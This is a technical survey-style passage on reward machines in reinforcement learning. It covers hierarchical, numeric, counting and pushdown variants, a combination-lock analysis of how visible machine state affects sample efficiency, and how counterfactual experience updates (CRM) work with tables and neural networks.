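The length of a description is separate from the number of memory values it can reach, as small machines running in parallel illustrate. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the parallel composition of two machines as a machine whose states are pairs, one state from each. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) specifies that an event moves every component that has a transition for it and leaves the others where they are. The combined machine gives a reward of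 1 when all components have reached their final states.

To reward collecting 20 items in any order, a designer can write 20 machines, each with one state for "missing" and one for "collected". Together they have 40 states and 20 transitions. Their joint state is a list of 20 yes-or-no values, so it can reach 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. For a building of 108 cells and an agent with four actions, the cross-product baseline's Q-table would have about 453 million entries, as many as if the designer had written out a single machine with all those states.

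The lower bound from equivalent histories applies to any kind of memory, including counters and stacks, so any deterministic device that reads labels and outputs the right rewards reaches at least as many memory values as the smallest reward machine has states. A richer formalism can shorten the specification, but it reduces the learner's task only if the policy can ignore part of the memory or if learning is shared between memory values.

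### Hierarchies of reward machines

A hierarchy of reward machines shortens descriptions in which the same sequence of events appears several times. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allow an edge of one machine to call another machine, as a program calls a subroutine. When the called machine reaches an accepting state, control returns to the calling machine, which moves to its next state. A call stack records where to resume. No machine may call itself, directly or through others, so the stack has a maximum depth. Every hierarchy therefore has an equivalent flat reward machine that expresses the same reward.

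Their running example is a crafting game in which making a book requires paper and leather, in either order, and then one more event. Paper and leather each require two events in sequence. The main machine has five states, including its accepting state, and calls the paper and leather machines in two places each. Each called machine has three states, which makes 11 in total. Flattening this hierarchy produces nine states, and merging one duplicate leaves eight. The hierarchy is easier to read, but the task reuses its parts too little for the hierarchy to save any states.

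The savings can be exponential when there is more reuse. The proof assumes that machines at height i call only machines at height i − 1, that each machine has one accepting state and no rejecting states, that every machine below the top one receives a call, and that the hierarchy is deterministic. Let U(i) be the number of states in a machine at height i, and E(i) the number of edges leaving each of its non-accepting states. The flat version then has F(1) = U(1) states at the lowest level, and

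F(i) = U(i) + (F(i−1) − 2) (U(i) − 1) E(i)

at each level above. The formula replaces each edge with a copy of the called machine. It subtracts 2 because the calling machine already has the states where the copy begins and ends.

The example that proves the theorem has one machine at each height. Each machine has three states in a line and calls the machine below it twice in a row. With h levels, the hierarchy has 3h states, while the flat machine has 2ʰ + 1. For h = 20, this is 60 states against 1,048,577. The result reverses if each machine has only two states and makes a single call. The hierarchy then has 2h states, while the flat machine has two, however large h is.

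The exponential example is less practical than it sounds. Its lowest machine requires event a and then event b, so the full task with h levels requires "a, b" 2ʰ⁻¹ times. At 20 levels, the agent must trigger more than a million events before it receives any reward. The flat machine's size grows exponentially with the number of levels but only in proportion to the length of the task. A hierarchy also doesn't stop arbitrary order from making the machine larger, since the main machine in the book example must include both orders.

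CRM works on the flat equivalent of the hierarchy because it needs a list of machine states to update. To learn on the hierarchy itself, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train a separate policy for each call and each event formula. The policies for event formulas share one store of experience, so a step taken toward one event can also train the policy for another.

The experiments compared handwritten hierarchical and flat machines on a 13 × 13 grid of four rooms, where stepping into lava ended the episode. On an easy task, making a bucket of milk, the hierarchy learned at about the same speed as the flat machine. On two longer tasks, including baking a cake, it learned faster than CRM and faster than a similar set of subtask policies on the flat machine. The comparison with subtask policies is more informative because both sides used the same policies for individual events and differed in whether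 they could call larger modules. The advantage was smaller without lava or on a small grid, where agents could reach the reward without much guidance.

### Numeric reward machines

Two kinds of reward machine are called "numeric". In the first, described in *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), a number changes the rewards but not the machine's memory. The agent has to visit objects a, b and c in order, and its reward at each step is minus its distance to the current target. Reaching the target moves the machine to the next state. Adding the distances leaves the machine with the same three states and the same transitions, so CRM works as usual.

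On 41 × 41 grids, agents with distance rewards learned faster than agents that used ordinary reward machines with automatically generated intermediate rewards. But when there was more than one target, the agents with distance rewards settled on longer routes than necessary. They found the shortest routes only after the designers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three.

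The second kind, from the 2025 paper on unordered tasks, does compress memory. A variable counts the remaining subtasks, and the machine reads whether the count has just fallen, reached zero or stayed the same. In the paper's delivery task, an agent collects boxes on a grid and carries them to a station one at a time. The machine needs only two states for any number of boxes, one for looking for a box and one for carrying it.

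An agent can't learn directly from these two states, because the best direction from a cell depends on which boxes are left. All stages of the search share one machine state, so the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned. Levina and colleagues therefore expand the numeric machine into an ordinary one before training, which brings back the exponential number of states. Their basic translation even creates separate states for different collection orders. Their improved version, the agenda reward machine, labels each state with the remaining subtasks and merges states that have the same label.

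CRM is only partly valid in this task, because boxes disappear when the agent collects them. After the agent has taken box 1, another visit to that cell triggers no event. If CRM used this visit to update a machine state in which box 1 was still uncollected, the agent would learn that the cell is empty in that state. CRM can safely update only the machine states that are still reachable from the current one.

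To reduce the amount to learn, the paper uses a coupled reward machine, which splits each choice among remaining subtasks into one state per subtask. The agent learns one movement policy per subtask and a separate estimate of how many steps each choice would leave until the end. For eight boxes on a 10 × 10 grid, a Q-table over the merged machine has 510 × 100 × 4 = 204,000 entries. The coupled version needs 9 × 100 × 4 = 3,600 movement values, for eight boxes and the station, plus 1,279 estimates of remaining steps. The number of estimates still grows exponentially with the number of boxes, but each is a single number rather than a table over cells and actions.

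In tests with a limit of one million steps, the coupled method found optimal policies for two and eight boxes. HRM was faster with two boxes but failed with eight, and the basic translation ran out of memory with more than five. In a version of the office where the agent delivered coffee to up to six rooms, the rooms stayed on the map and CRM could update every state, but the coupled method still learned faster. On a task where a simulated running robot had to reach three positions, the coupled method learned more slowly than CRM at first, but it was the only method that succeeded with four.

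### Counting reward automata

A counting reward automaton is a finite-state machine with one or more counters. Each transition can check whether a counter is zero and can add or subtract a fixed amount. In the letter task of Bester and colleagues, the automaton needs two states and one counter. It adds 1 for each A, changes state at B, and subtracts 1 for each C until the counter reaches zero. The same automaton works for every N. With two or more counters, a counting reward automaton can simulate any computer program.

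The learner still needs a separate memory value for each combination of state and counter values. If each of c counters can take G values, there are |U| × Gᶜ combinations. Counterfactual updates work, and tabular Q-learning with them converges under the usual conditions. However, each environment step may require an update for every combination. Bester and colleagues suggest limiting the updates to counter values that have already occurred.

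The main experiment used a similar letter task with one extra letter in the middle. The counting automaton needed fewer environment steps than CRM, with or without reward shaping. However, CRM used a separate machine and a newly trained policy for each N, while the counting automaton used one policy for all of them. Much of the difference may therefore come from training once instead of many times. A reward machine with a fixed maximum N could also have covered all the cases with one policy.

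Another of their tasks, collecting and delivering one item of mail, supports this reading. It requires no counting, and the two methods performed about equally because their updates are equivalent there. In a harder office task, the agent collected an unknown amount of mail, made one coffee per item and delivered everything. The counting automaton needed three states and two counters, while the reward machine needed a separate state for each combination of state and counter values. The agent also learned faster with the automaton, which is harder to explain, because a reward machine with all those states allows the same counterfactual updates.

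### Pushdown reward machines

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list of symbols of which the machine can read and change only the top one. Unlike the call stack in a hierarchy, this stack has no fixed maximum depth. A machine with one stack can express more rewards than a machine with one counter, but fewer than a machine with two.

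In the maze task, an agent must find a treasure and then retrace its path to the exit. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, it removes the top symbol if the agent's move is the opposite of that symbol. Four machine states are enough for paths of any length, but the stack can hold any path. With four directions, there are about 1.5 × 10¹² possible stacks of up to 20 moves.

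A policy that reads the whole stack has to treat each possible stack as a separate memory value. The paper's alternative is a policy that reads only the top k symbols. In the maze, one symbol is enough because the top of the stack determines the next move back. The policy then has to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. The machine still stores the complete path to compute rewards.

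This shortcut doesn't work for every task. In the PaintWorld test, the stack held one symbol for each of up to five paint stains, and the agent had to request exactly one unit of soap per stain. Only an agent that could see all five symbols learned to do so every time. Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking whether the top k symbols are enough. It compares the values and best actions of full stacks that share those k symbols. This requires solving the full problem first, so the check can't save work on the task it is checking.

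In the experiments, agents that read only the top symbol of the stack learned the maze task on grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, while agents that read the whole stack learned it only on the 5 × 5 grid. A counting automaton can also represent the maze task by encoding the path as a number in base 4, but the counter values grow exponentially with the length of the path. This agent solved only the smallest maze with ordinary Q-learning and none with counterfactual updates. These failures are weak evidence about sample efficiency, because updating such large counters took so long that episodes probably reached a limit on computing time.

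Varricchione and colleagues leave counterfactual updates for pushdown machines to future work. Updating every possible stack after each step would be impractical for long paths, although a method limited to the top symbols might avoid this. They adapted HRM by using subtask policies that read only the top of the stack. In a parcel-delivery task on a 20 × 20 grid, agents trained this way needed fewer episodes than Q-learning agents. Some agents trained on four deliveries per episode could then complete eight.

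## Does a smaller reward description alone reduce the samples needed?

A smaller reward description does not by itself reduce the number of samples needed. The savings depend on how much of the description the learner can see. For example, a combination lock may have a reward machine with 21 states. A learner may need a trillion attempts to open the lock if it sees none of the machine, about 60 if it sees part of it, and one if it sees all of it.

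The lock has four buttons and a secret code of 20 presses. Every episode lasts exactly 20 presses and ends with a reward of 1 if they all match the code, and 0 otherwise. The environment has a single state, so the learner's observation is the same after every press. The label at each step is the button pressed.

The machine tracks the number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 19, and has one more state for episodes that already contain a mistake. With 21 states and four labels, it has 84 entries. A history table for four labels and 20 steps has about 1.5 × 10¹² rows, 17 billion times as many as the machine has entries. The code alone determines the machine, so the machine can be stored in five bytes, at two bits per press.

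### When the machine is hidden

Suppose the learner sees only its own presses and the final reward, which is the usual black-box setup that Toro Icarte and colleagues criticize. A failed episode rules out only one of the 4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 possible codes, because it doesn't show where the mistake was. A learner that never repeats a code could fail 4²⁰ − 1 times before succeeding, and if all codes are equally likely, it fails about 5.5 × 10¹¹ times on average.

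No strategy can improve on this. Every episode before the first success returns the same 20 zeros, so until then any strategy is equivalent to trying codes from a list fixed in advance, and n episodes cover at most n codes.

Telling the learner that the machine is small doesn't help, because there are 4²⁰ lock machines, one for each code, all the same size. The learner also can't infer the right one from a record of failures, because nearly all of the machines fit that record equally well. The code contains 40 bits of information, and the first failed episode provides about 10⁻¹² of a bit.

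This kind of lock is a standard hard case in the theory of reinforcement learning with hidden states. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that a learner needs on the order of A^(m−1) samples for a lock with A actions and episodes of m steps. That lock has only two hidden states, good and bad, so even one bit of hidden memory can make this many samples necessary. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares a similar lock to a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each code is a separate machine, and trying one gives the learner almost no information about the rest.

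### When the learner can see the machine state

Now suppose a display shows the current machine state after each press, but the learner doesn't know the rules. The learner can repeat the presses it knows lead forward, then try a new button at the first state where it doesn't know which button to press. If the button is wrong, the machine moves to the failed state, which the learner can recognize because no press leads out of it.

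Each of the 20 positions has three wrong buttons, so the learner fails at most 3 × 20 = 60 times. On average it tries 1.5 wrong buttons per position and fails 30 times. No strategy can guarantee fewer than 60 failures, because each failed episode rules out only one button at one position.

The display helps by showing the learner which histories are equivalent. The learner could already remember its presses without it. If the first press is wrong, all 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to continue are equally useless. A learner that can see the failed state discards them all at once, while a learner with a hidden machine has to rule them out one by one.

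Giving a reward of 1/20 for each correct press until the first mistake has the same effect. The machine still has 21 states and 84 entries, and only the reward values change. But the learner can now tell from the reward alone whether each press was right, so it again needs at most 60 failed episodes. Two hidden machines of the same size can therefore differ by a factor of 18 billion in the samples they require.

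A visible state helps only if the learner explores deliberately. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that choosing actions uniformly at random takes exponentially long to open a lock even when all its states are visible. Random presses open the 20-press lock once in 4²⁰ episodes on average, whatever the display shows. The cross-product baseline can have this problem too. If tabular Q-learning starts with every value at 0, all of its values stay at 0 until the first reward. Until then, all the buttons are tied, so if it breaks ties at random, it presses buttons at random.

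### When the learner can see the rules

If the learner also has the machine's rules, it can look up the button that leads forward from each state, so it opens the lock on the first attempt.

| What the learner can see | Most failed episodes | Average | Most failures, for A actions and H steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the final reward | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | Aᴴ − 1 |
| the machine state | 60 | 30 | (A − 1) H |
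| the machine's rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row depends on a very simple environment. A learner that knows the rules has no uncertainty about the reward, but it may still have to learn how the environment responds to its actions. Suppose the buttons are unmarked, and the learner must press a button to find out which label it produces. If it knows the rules, it can test three buttons in its first episode and work out the fourth by elimination, so it loses at most one episode. A learner that sees the machine state but doesn't know the rules can still lose 60 episodes.

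Access to the reward rules can save samples even when the rules aren't compact. A learner with the full history table could search its 1.5 × 10¹² rows for the one with a reward of 1, then open the lock on its first attempt. The search would take far more computation than reading the reward machine's 84 entries, but no additional episodes.

### Exploring before the reward is known

In the version with unmarked buttons, the test presses would be equally useful for any code, so the learner could make them before anyone chose one. Lin and Zhang prove more generally that an agent can explore an environment without receiving any reward and collect enough data to plan for any non-Markovian reward specified later.

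The number of exploration episodes is at most

c · [ |S|⁵ |A|³ H² G² ι / ε² + |S|⁴ |A| H⁴ G ι³ / ε ]

Here G is the maximum return, ε is the loss in return caused by limited data, and c is a constant. The factor ι is the logarithm of |S| |A| H G / (ρ ε), where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the horizon and the maximum return. The number of machine states and the number of rows in a reward table do not appear in it.

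The agent explores in two stages. First, for each environment state, it sets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that visit it often. Then it runs policies picked at random from this collection and estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. The estimates may be poor for states that no policy can reach often, but those states have little effect on any policy's return.

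The proof relies on what Lin and Zhang call a simulation lemma, which compares one policy's return in two environments with the same rewards but slightly different transition probabilities. The difference in return is at most G times the sum of the errors in those probabilities, with each error weighted by how often the policy takes the corresponding action. For example, suppose that for each state and action, the errors add up to at most 0.001. Over 20 steps, with a maximum return of 1, the returns can differ by at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.02.

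To prove the lemma, Lin and Zhang replace the true probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time. Each replacement slightly changes how likely the different histories are, and no history is worth more than G. The argument works however the reward depends on the history, so it covers machines, tables and any other way of describing the reward. Earlier versions of the lemma required a Markovian reward.

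This generality raises the bound because Lin and Zhang's analysis has to control the error for every combination of state, action and next state. They cite an earlier method for Markovian rewards that needs on the order of |S|² |A| H⁵ / ε² episodes, and its analysis only has to control errors in the average value of the next state.

The formula gives impractically large numbers of episodes. For the office gridworld with 20-step episodes, a maximum return of 1, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ episodes, even without the constant c. If the agent knew that its moves were deterministic, it could learn the same map by trying each of the 432 cell-action pairs once. The bound is much more useful for showing which quantities affect the number of episodes than for estimating how long exploration takes.

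For the planning stage, Lin and Zhang assume the agent has an approximate planner that takes any estimated environment and any non-Markovian reward and returns a policy within α of the best possible return. The final policy is then within ε + α of optimal. They don't say how to build such a planner for arbitrary rewards, and if a reward table has no pattern, the planner might have to check every possible history.

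Value iteration is a suitable planner for a reward machine. It works backward from the end of the episode and finds an exact optimum over the pairs (s, u), so α is 0. For coffee and mail over 20 steps, this takes 108 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 34,560 updates, while the agent could produce about 10¹² histories. The advantage of a small machine over a large known table is therefore in computation.

None of this helps with the hidden lock. Its environment has one state, so the learner has no other states to explore, and the only difficulty is that it doesn't know the reward.

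### Experiments with visible and hidden state

Yuan and Xie tested a smaller lock in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). It had ten positions and two actions, and a wrong action sent the agent back to the start. Both agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. The agent that saw its current position learned the code within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw only its past actions still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

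With two actions, random play would get ten right in a row about once every 2,000 steps, so the rarity of the reward can't fully explain this failure. The network probably also had trouble learning that different histories led to the same position. The first agent had only ten possible inputs, whereas the second had a new input for every sequence of past actions.

Yuan and Xie found a similar gap when they trained language models on logic puzzles, with a reward only for a complete solution. Here the state was the current board, which summarizes the earlier moves much as a machine state does. The table shows the success rates of one model, Qwen3-4B, with three kinds of input:

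| Puzzle | Past moves only | Past moves and boards | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |

In Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the improvement came from showing the models the board, and leaving out the redundant history helped further. Models can sometimes do well without the board, as they did in Sudoku. The models had to answer with a move, without written reasoning. When they could reason in writing, they often worked out future boards themselves, so the gap might be smaller in normal use.

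*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test with reward machines. It compared agents on four tasks, including mining gold, driving past a traffic light and cleaning a kitchen. One agent received the true labels, which are enough to compute the exact machine state. Another had no access to the machine and relied on its own memory of past observations. The agent with true labels learned the tasks, while the memory-only agent made little progress on any of them.

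Some of this gap may come from extra information in the labels. In the driving task, an agent that reverses through the intersection can't see whether the light is red, but the true label records it. However, a third agent did about as well by estimating the machine state from its observations. Li and colleagues had to train this estimator on 2,000 episodes marked with the true machine states, which took between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps in the three larger tasks. A fair count of samples should include those steps.

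*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* studies agents that have to learn what to remember. It compares five networks with memory and one without on three tasks, with and without a bonus for reaching situations new to the agent. The software for one task records the true machine state at every step, but the agents never receive it, so the study doesn't test how many samples they would save by seeing it. It does show that the size of a hidden machine poorly predicts the difficulty of a task.

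In one path-finding task, an agent crosses a grid on an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends it back to the start, and the path changes between episodes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a reward machine needs only one state. Even so, without a bonus, no network succeeded in more than 20% of episodes after 20 million steps. The agent has to remember where the path is, and the reward machine doesn't store that information about the environment. Showing the agent the machine's state wouldn't help, because that state never changes.

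Another task shows the agent ten symbols, each one of four kinds, and asks for them in reverse order. Its reward machine has to distinguish 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. Two standard memory networks, GRU and LSTM, still learned to reproduce the whole sequence about 90% of the time. Their success rate first stayed above 50% after about two million steps. Two other memory networks almost never succeeded, so the type of network mattered a lot, but the machine's million states did not by themselves prevent learning.

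Adding rewards along the way had much the same effect in the path task as in the lock task. When the agent also earned 0.1 for each new step along the path, the success rates of the two best networks rose from about 17% to 75% and 67%, without any bonus. This reward was much easier to learn from, even though it needs a larger machine because one state can't track progress along the path.

With the original reward, the exploration bonus also raised the success rates of the two memory networks to 56% and 63%, but it reduced that of the network without memory from 6% to almost zero. A small penalty for leaving the path did not change the best possible policy, but without a bonus every agent learned to avoid the penalty by staying on squares it knew were safe, and its success rate fell to zero.

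In the third task, an agent has to find an object near the start and later choose the matching one at a distant junction. Without a bonus, GRU and LSTM agents did no better than chance. The researchers could still identify the object fairly reliably from the networks' internal memory, even in an untrained network. They ran this check on only two training runs per setting, but it suggests that the agents already had the information and hadn't learned to use it. With one of the bonuses, the same networks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

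## How can one step of experience update every machine state?

A learner that can see the machine's rules can work out the reward a step would have earned in every machine state. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses this to turn each environment step into |U| updates, one for each machine state. Each update combines the real environment transition with a hypothetical machine state.

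### The procedure

Suppose the agent is in environment state s and machine state u, takes action a, and lands in s′. CRM then does the following:

1. It computes the label ℓ = L(s, a, s′).
2. For every machine state ū in U, it looks up the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, ℓ) and the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, ℓ).
3. It updates the Q-value of action a in every pair (s, ū).
4. It moves the real machine from u to δᵤ(u, ℓ), and the agent chooses its next action from there.

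One step therefore produces a set of |U| experiences:

{ (s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′) : ū ∈ U }

Each of them goes through the usual Q-learning update:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

If s′ or ū′ is terminal, the term with the maximum is zero. In a general reward machine, r̄ is the value of ū's reward function for the step (s, a, s′). The pseudocode is only two lines longer than the cross-product baseline's.

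### One step with numbers

In the two-state coffee machine example, every Q-value is 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. An agent without coffee moves down from cell (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4), and the label is "office".

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

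The value of this move with coffee rises to 0.5, although the agent has never held coffee. The baseline would update only the first row, so it would learn nothing from the step. The episode continues because the real machine is still in u₀. If the agent leaves and enters the office again by the same move, the value rises to 0.75, and then to 0.875 on a third visit.

The value also spreads backward before the agent finds any coffee. Suppose that after the first office visit, the agent moves down from (4, 6) to (4, 5). The label is empty, so a machine in u₁ would stay there, and the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of that move with coffee rises to 0.225. By the time the agent first picks up coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office.

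One step can also update the machines of other tasks that share the environment. The machines for the four office tasks have 12 states in total, so one step into the office gives 12 updates, even if the agent was on patrol at the time. Three of the updates have a reward of 1: coffee delivery with coffee in hand, mail delivery with mail in hand, and the joint delivery with both.

With the baseline, random presses open the 20-press lock once in 4²⁰ episodes on average. With CRM, the first press of the code's last button gives a reward of 1 in the machine state for 19 correct presses, whatever state the real machine is in. The next press of the 19th button then raises that button's value in the state for 18 correct presses, and so on back to the start. Each of these presses takes about four random tries, so the values reach the first position after about 80 presses, or four episodes. The values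 may be tiny by then, but every wrong button still has a value of 0, so the greedy policy opens the lock.

### Why the extra experiences are valid

The machine state does not affect how the environment moves, so a real transition from s to s′ is a fair sample for every machine state ū, not just the one the machine was in.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning requires each update to use a next state drawn from the correct distribution. All of CRM's updates do, so the proof applies unchanged. CRM also makes the exploration requirement easier to meet. For coffee and mail, the baseline has to try every action in every pair (s, u), a total of 1,728 combinations. With CRM, trying an action in a cell updates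 all four machine states, so the 432 combinations of cell and action are enough.

However, all |U| updates use the same sample of the environment. If a move sometimes slips, one slip affects the values for every machine state, and the agent still has to repeat the move to learn how often it slips.

The learner must also not use the result of a step to choose which values to update. Suppose a move into the office works four times in five. A learner that updated the "has coffee" value only after successful moves would learn a value as if the move always worked. CRM avoids this bias by updating the values for every machine state after every step.

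*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) adapts the method to environments where past events change the transition probabilities. In one of its test cases, a patient starts to recover without medicine after the agent has modified genes at sites 1, 2, 1 and 4, in that order. An automaton for this sequence needs five states, four before the sequence is complete and one after. A step taken before completion is a valid sample for the first four states but not for the fifth, where symptoms develop differently. The adapted method therefore updates only states with the same transition probabilities as the current one. The delivery task of Levina and colleagues needs a similar restriction because its boxes disappear.

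### Updates that cost time or go to waste

CRM saves environment steps by doing more computation on each one. Four updates per step take little computation, but the machine for collecting 20 items in any order would need 1,048,576 updates per step. The updates can run in parallel, and Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a learner with too many machine states could update a random subset. This introduces no bias because the random choice does not depend on the step's outcome.

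Some updates are for pairs that can never occur, such as standing on a coffee cell without coffee. In the coffee-and-mail task, these impossible pairs account for 28 of the 1,728 Q-values. They do no harm in a table, because a possible pair leads only to other possible pairs, so its target never uses an impossible one. A neural network uses the same weights for all pairs, so the impossible ones take up part of the training and could affect the other estimates.

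### From tables to neural networks

CRM was developed from Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the algorithm in the 2018 paper. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. With tables, the two methods are identical, since splitting one table over (s, u, a) into |U| tables over (s, a) doesn't change any of the values.

QRM and CRM differ when neural networks replace the tables. QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as part of its input. In the water world, Toro Icarte and colleagues got similar results from both, but CRM needed a much larger network. Each QRM network had six hidden layers of 64 units, and the CRM network had three of 1,024. Each QRM network therefore had about 20,000 weights between hidden layers, and the CRM network had about 2.1 million. QRM's networks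 would together match that total at about 100 machine states.

CRM's main advantage is that it fits into existing algorithms with little extra code. Deep Q-learning stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. At each step, CRM adds |U| experiences to the buffer instead of one, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. In the water world, the researchers also multiplied the buffer size and the batch size by |U|. For a machine with three states, the buffer held 150,000 experiences instead of 50,000, so it still covered the last 50,000 environment steps, and each batch had 96 experiences instead of 32.

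The same change works for algorithms that handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Toro Icarte and colleagues used CRM with one such algorithm, DDPG, and said it was unclear how to combine DDPG with QRM. Sun and Lespérance added CRM to two newer algorithms, SAC and TD3, in *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*. These algorithms train a policy network as well as a value network. Both networks learn from the counterfactual experiences, so the policy is also trained for machine states that the agent has not yet reached.

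### Why the learner has to be off-policy

Q-learning, DDPG, SAC and TD3 are all off-policy. CRM needs an off-policy method because the agent chooses its actions for the machine state it is really in, but CRM uses the resulting experience to update the other machine states too. Suppose an agent without coffee moves up from (4, 5) to (4, 6) and then left to the coffee cell. If the agent already had coffee, the best move from (4, 6) would be down, toward the office. Q-learning's target uses the value of moving down, so it handles the counterfactual experience correctly. SARSA's target would use the value of moving left, so SARSA would estimate the value of carrying coffee away from the office.

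Sun and Lespérance also tried CRM with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and found that the combination learned very poorly. They saw no clear way to use counterfactual experiences in on-policy methods.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes a way to use counterfactual experiences with PPO. PPO evaluates an action by the rewards that follow it, so it needs whole trajectories rather than separate steps. The method copies a recorded trajectory, starts the automaton in a different state, and runs it on the same labels. For example, an agent without coffee might move down twice from (4, 6) and enter the office, which earns no reward. If the copy starts in the "has coffee" state, the second move earns a reward of 1, and with γ = 0.9 the first move has a return of 0.9.

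Relabeling whole trajectories gives less variety than relabeling single steps. In the coffee-and-mail task, the four copies of a trajectory start in four different machine states. After the agent picks up coffee, the copies occupy only two states, and after it also picks up the mail, they are all in the same state. From then on the copies are identical, while CRM would still update four different states at every step. The actions in the copies still come from the policy for the original machine state, so the data remain off-policy. Voloshin and colleagues found that their replay method sped up learning in every test environment except a driving simulator, where they used PPO.

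### Tasks in temporal logic and tasks with deadlines

Voloshin and colleagues designed their method for linear temporal logic (LTL), which can describe tasks that never end, such as "keep visiting the yellow and red zones forever and never enter the blue one". The agent succeeds if it returns infinitely often to an accepting state of the corresponding automaton. LTL automata can express requirements on infinite behavior that reward machines can't.

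Some of these automata include jumps, which the agent can take without moving in the environment. For the task "eventually reach the yellow zone and stay there", the automaton has one state for an agent still on its way, one for an agent that has committed to staying, and one for failure. The agent decides when to jump from the first state to the second, and it fails if it is outside the zone at any point afterward. Since a jump leaves the environment unchanged, the learner can generate an experience for it at any time. Each real step gives three ordinary experiences, one for each state, and another for the jump.

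Voloshin and colleagues describe CRM as a special case of their method, limited to finite tasks and discrete actions. They are wrong about discrete actions, since Toro Icarte and colleagues had already used CRM on a simulated robot with continuous actions.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, developed a similar method for Q-learning, called counterfactual imagining. They combined it with a reward that grows with the number of times the agent has reached an accepting state. The Q-table leaves out this count, so it doesn't get larger. Their convergence guarantee still holds with the extra updates because, as in CRM, every imagined experience follows the true transition probabilities. The method did especially well on a slippery frozen lake where the agent could keep returning to either of two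 camps. Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute this to the agent learning about both options from each step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a longer work, presents the same method.

*About Time* (2025) extends the idea to reward machines with clocks, where the reward depends on when events happen as well as on their order. The memory includes the clock readings, so the learner can calculate what a step would have earned at a different time or after a different delay. In one test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger, visit a green location and reach the destination within several time limits. Updates for other clock readings and delays raised the agent's returns and shortened its trips, even without updates for other machine states.

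### Where the rules and labels come from

All these methods need the rules of the machine or automaton, but these rules may be a guess that the learner revises. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, for example, runs QRM on its current guess and changes the machine when the observed rewards contradict it. Until the guess is right, the updates may use incorrect rewards in many machine states at once.

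The methods also need correct labels. If a detector wrongly reports "office" in a corridor, CRM raises the value of walking there with coffee, even if the agent has no coffee and receives no reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function by putting formulas on the machine's edges. These formulas test the agent's observation directly, such as whether a coordinate is above some value. In the paper's experiments, agents did as well as with existing reward-machine methods. Somebody still has to supply the right formulas, or the learner has to find them.

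### When no machine state would have earned a reward

CRM helps most when the agent can happen to do a later part of a task before finishing the earlier parts. In its first task, the simulated running robot runs back and forth between points A and B. While trying to reach B, it may touch A by accident, and CRM can use that step to learn about the stage in which A is the target.

In the second task, the robot has to pass B, C, D and E on its way to F, where it receives a reward of 1000. The machine advances at each point. The robot can't reach F without passing the other points, so the machine is already in its last state when the robot arrives. No earlier step would have earned the reward in any machine state. CRM still helped a little in some runs, but Toro Icarte and colleagues found its performance unreliable.

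Hindsight experience replay (HER), an earlier method from robotics, can create useful experience even in this situation. It works with policies that take a goal as an input. If an agent sets out for the office and ends up in cell (2, 7), HER stores a copy of the episode with (2, 7) as the goal, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching that cell. The neural network then has to generalize from the places the agent has reached to the one it needs to reach.

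HER changes the goal, while CRM keeps the task and changes how much of it the agent has already done. CRM therefore produces experience about the actual task and works even with a table, where nothing generalizes from one cell to another. It also handles loops and rules such as "touch red, then green, and nothing else", which Toro Icarte and colleagues note that HER's goals can't express. However, HER can train a policy that reaches goals it has never seen, and they did not know how to train one that handles unseen reward machines in the same way. They also compare CRM with counterfactual data augmentation, which combines independent parts of two real experiences to build new ones. CRM needs only one real experience because it uses the reward machine to generate the others.

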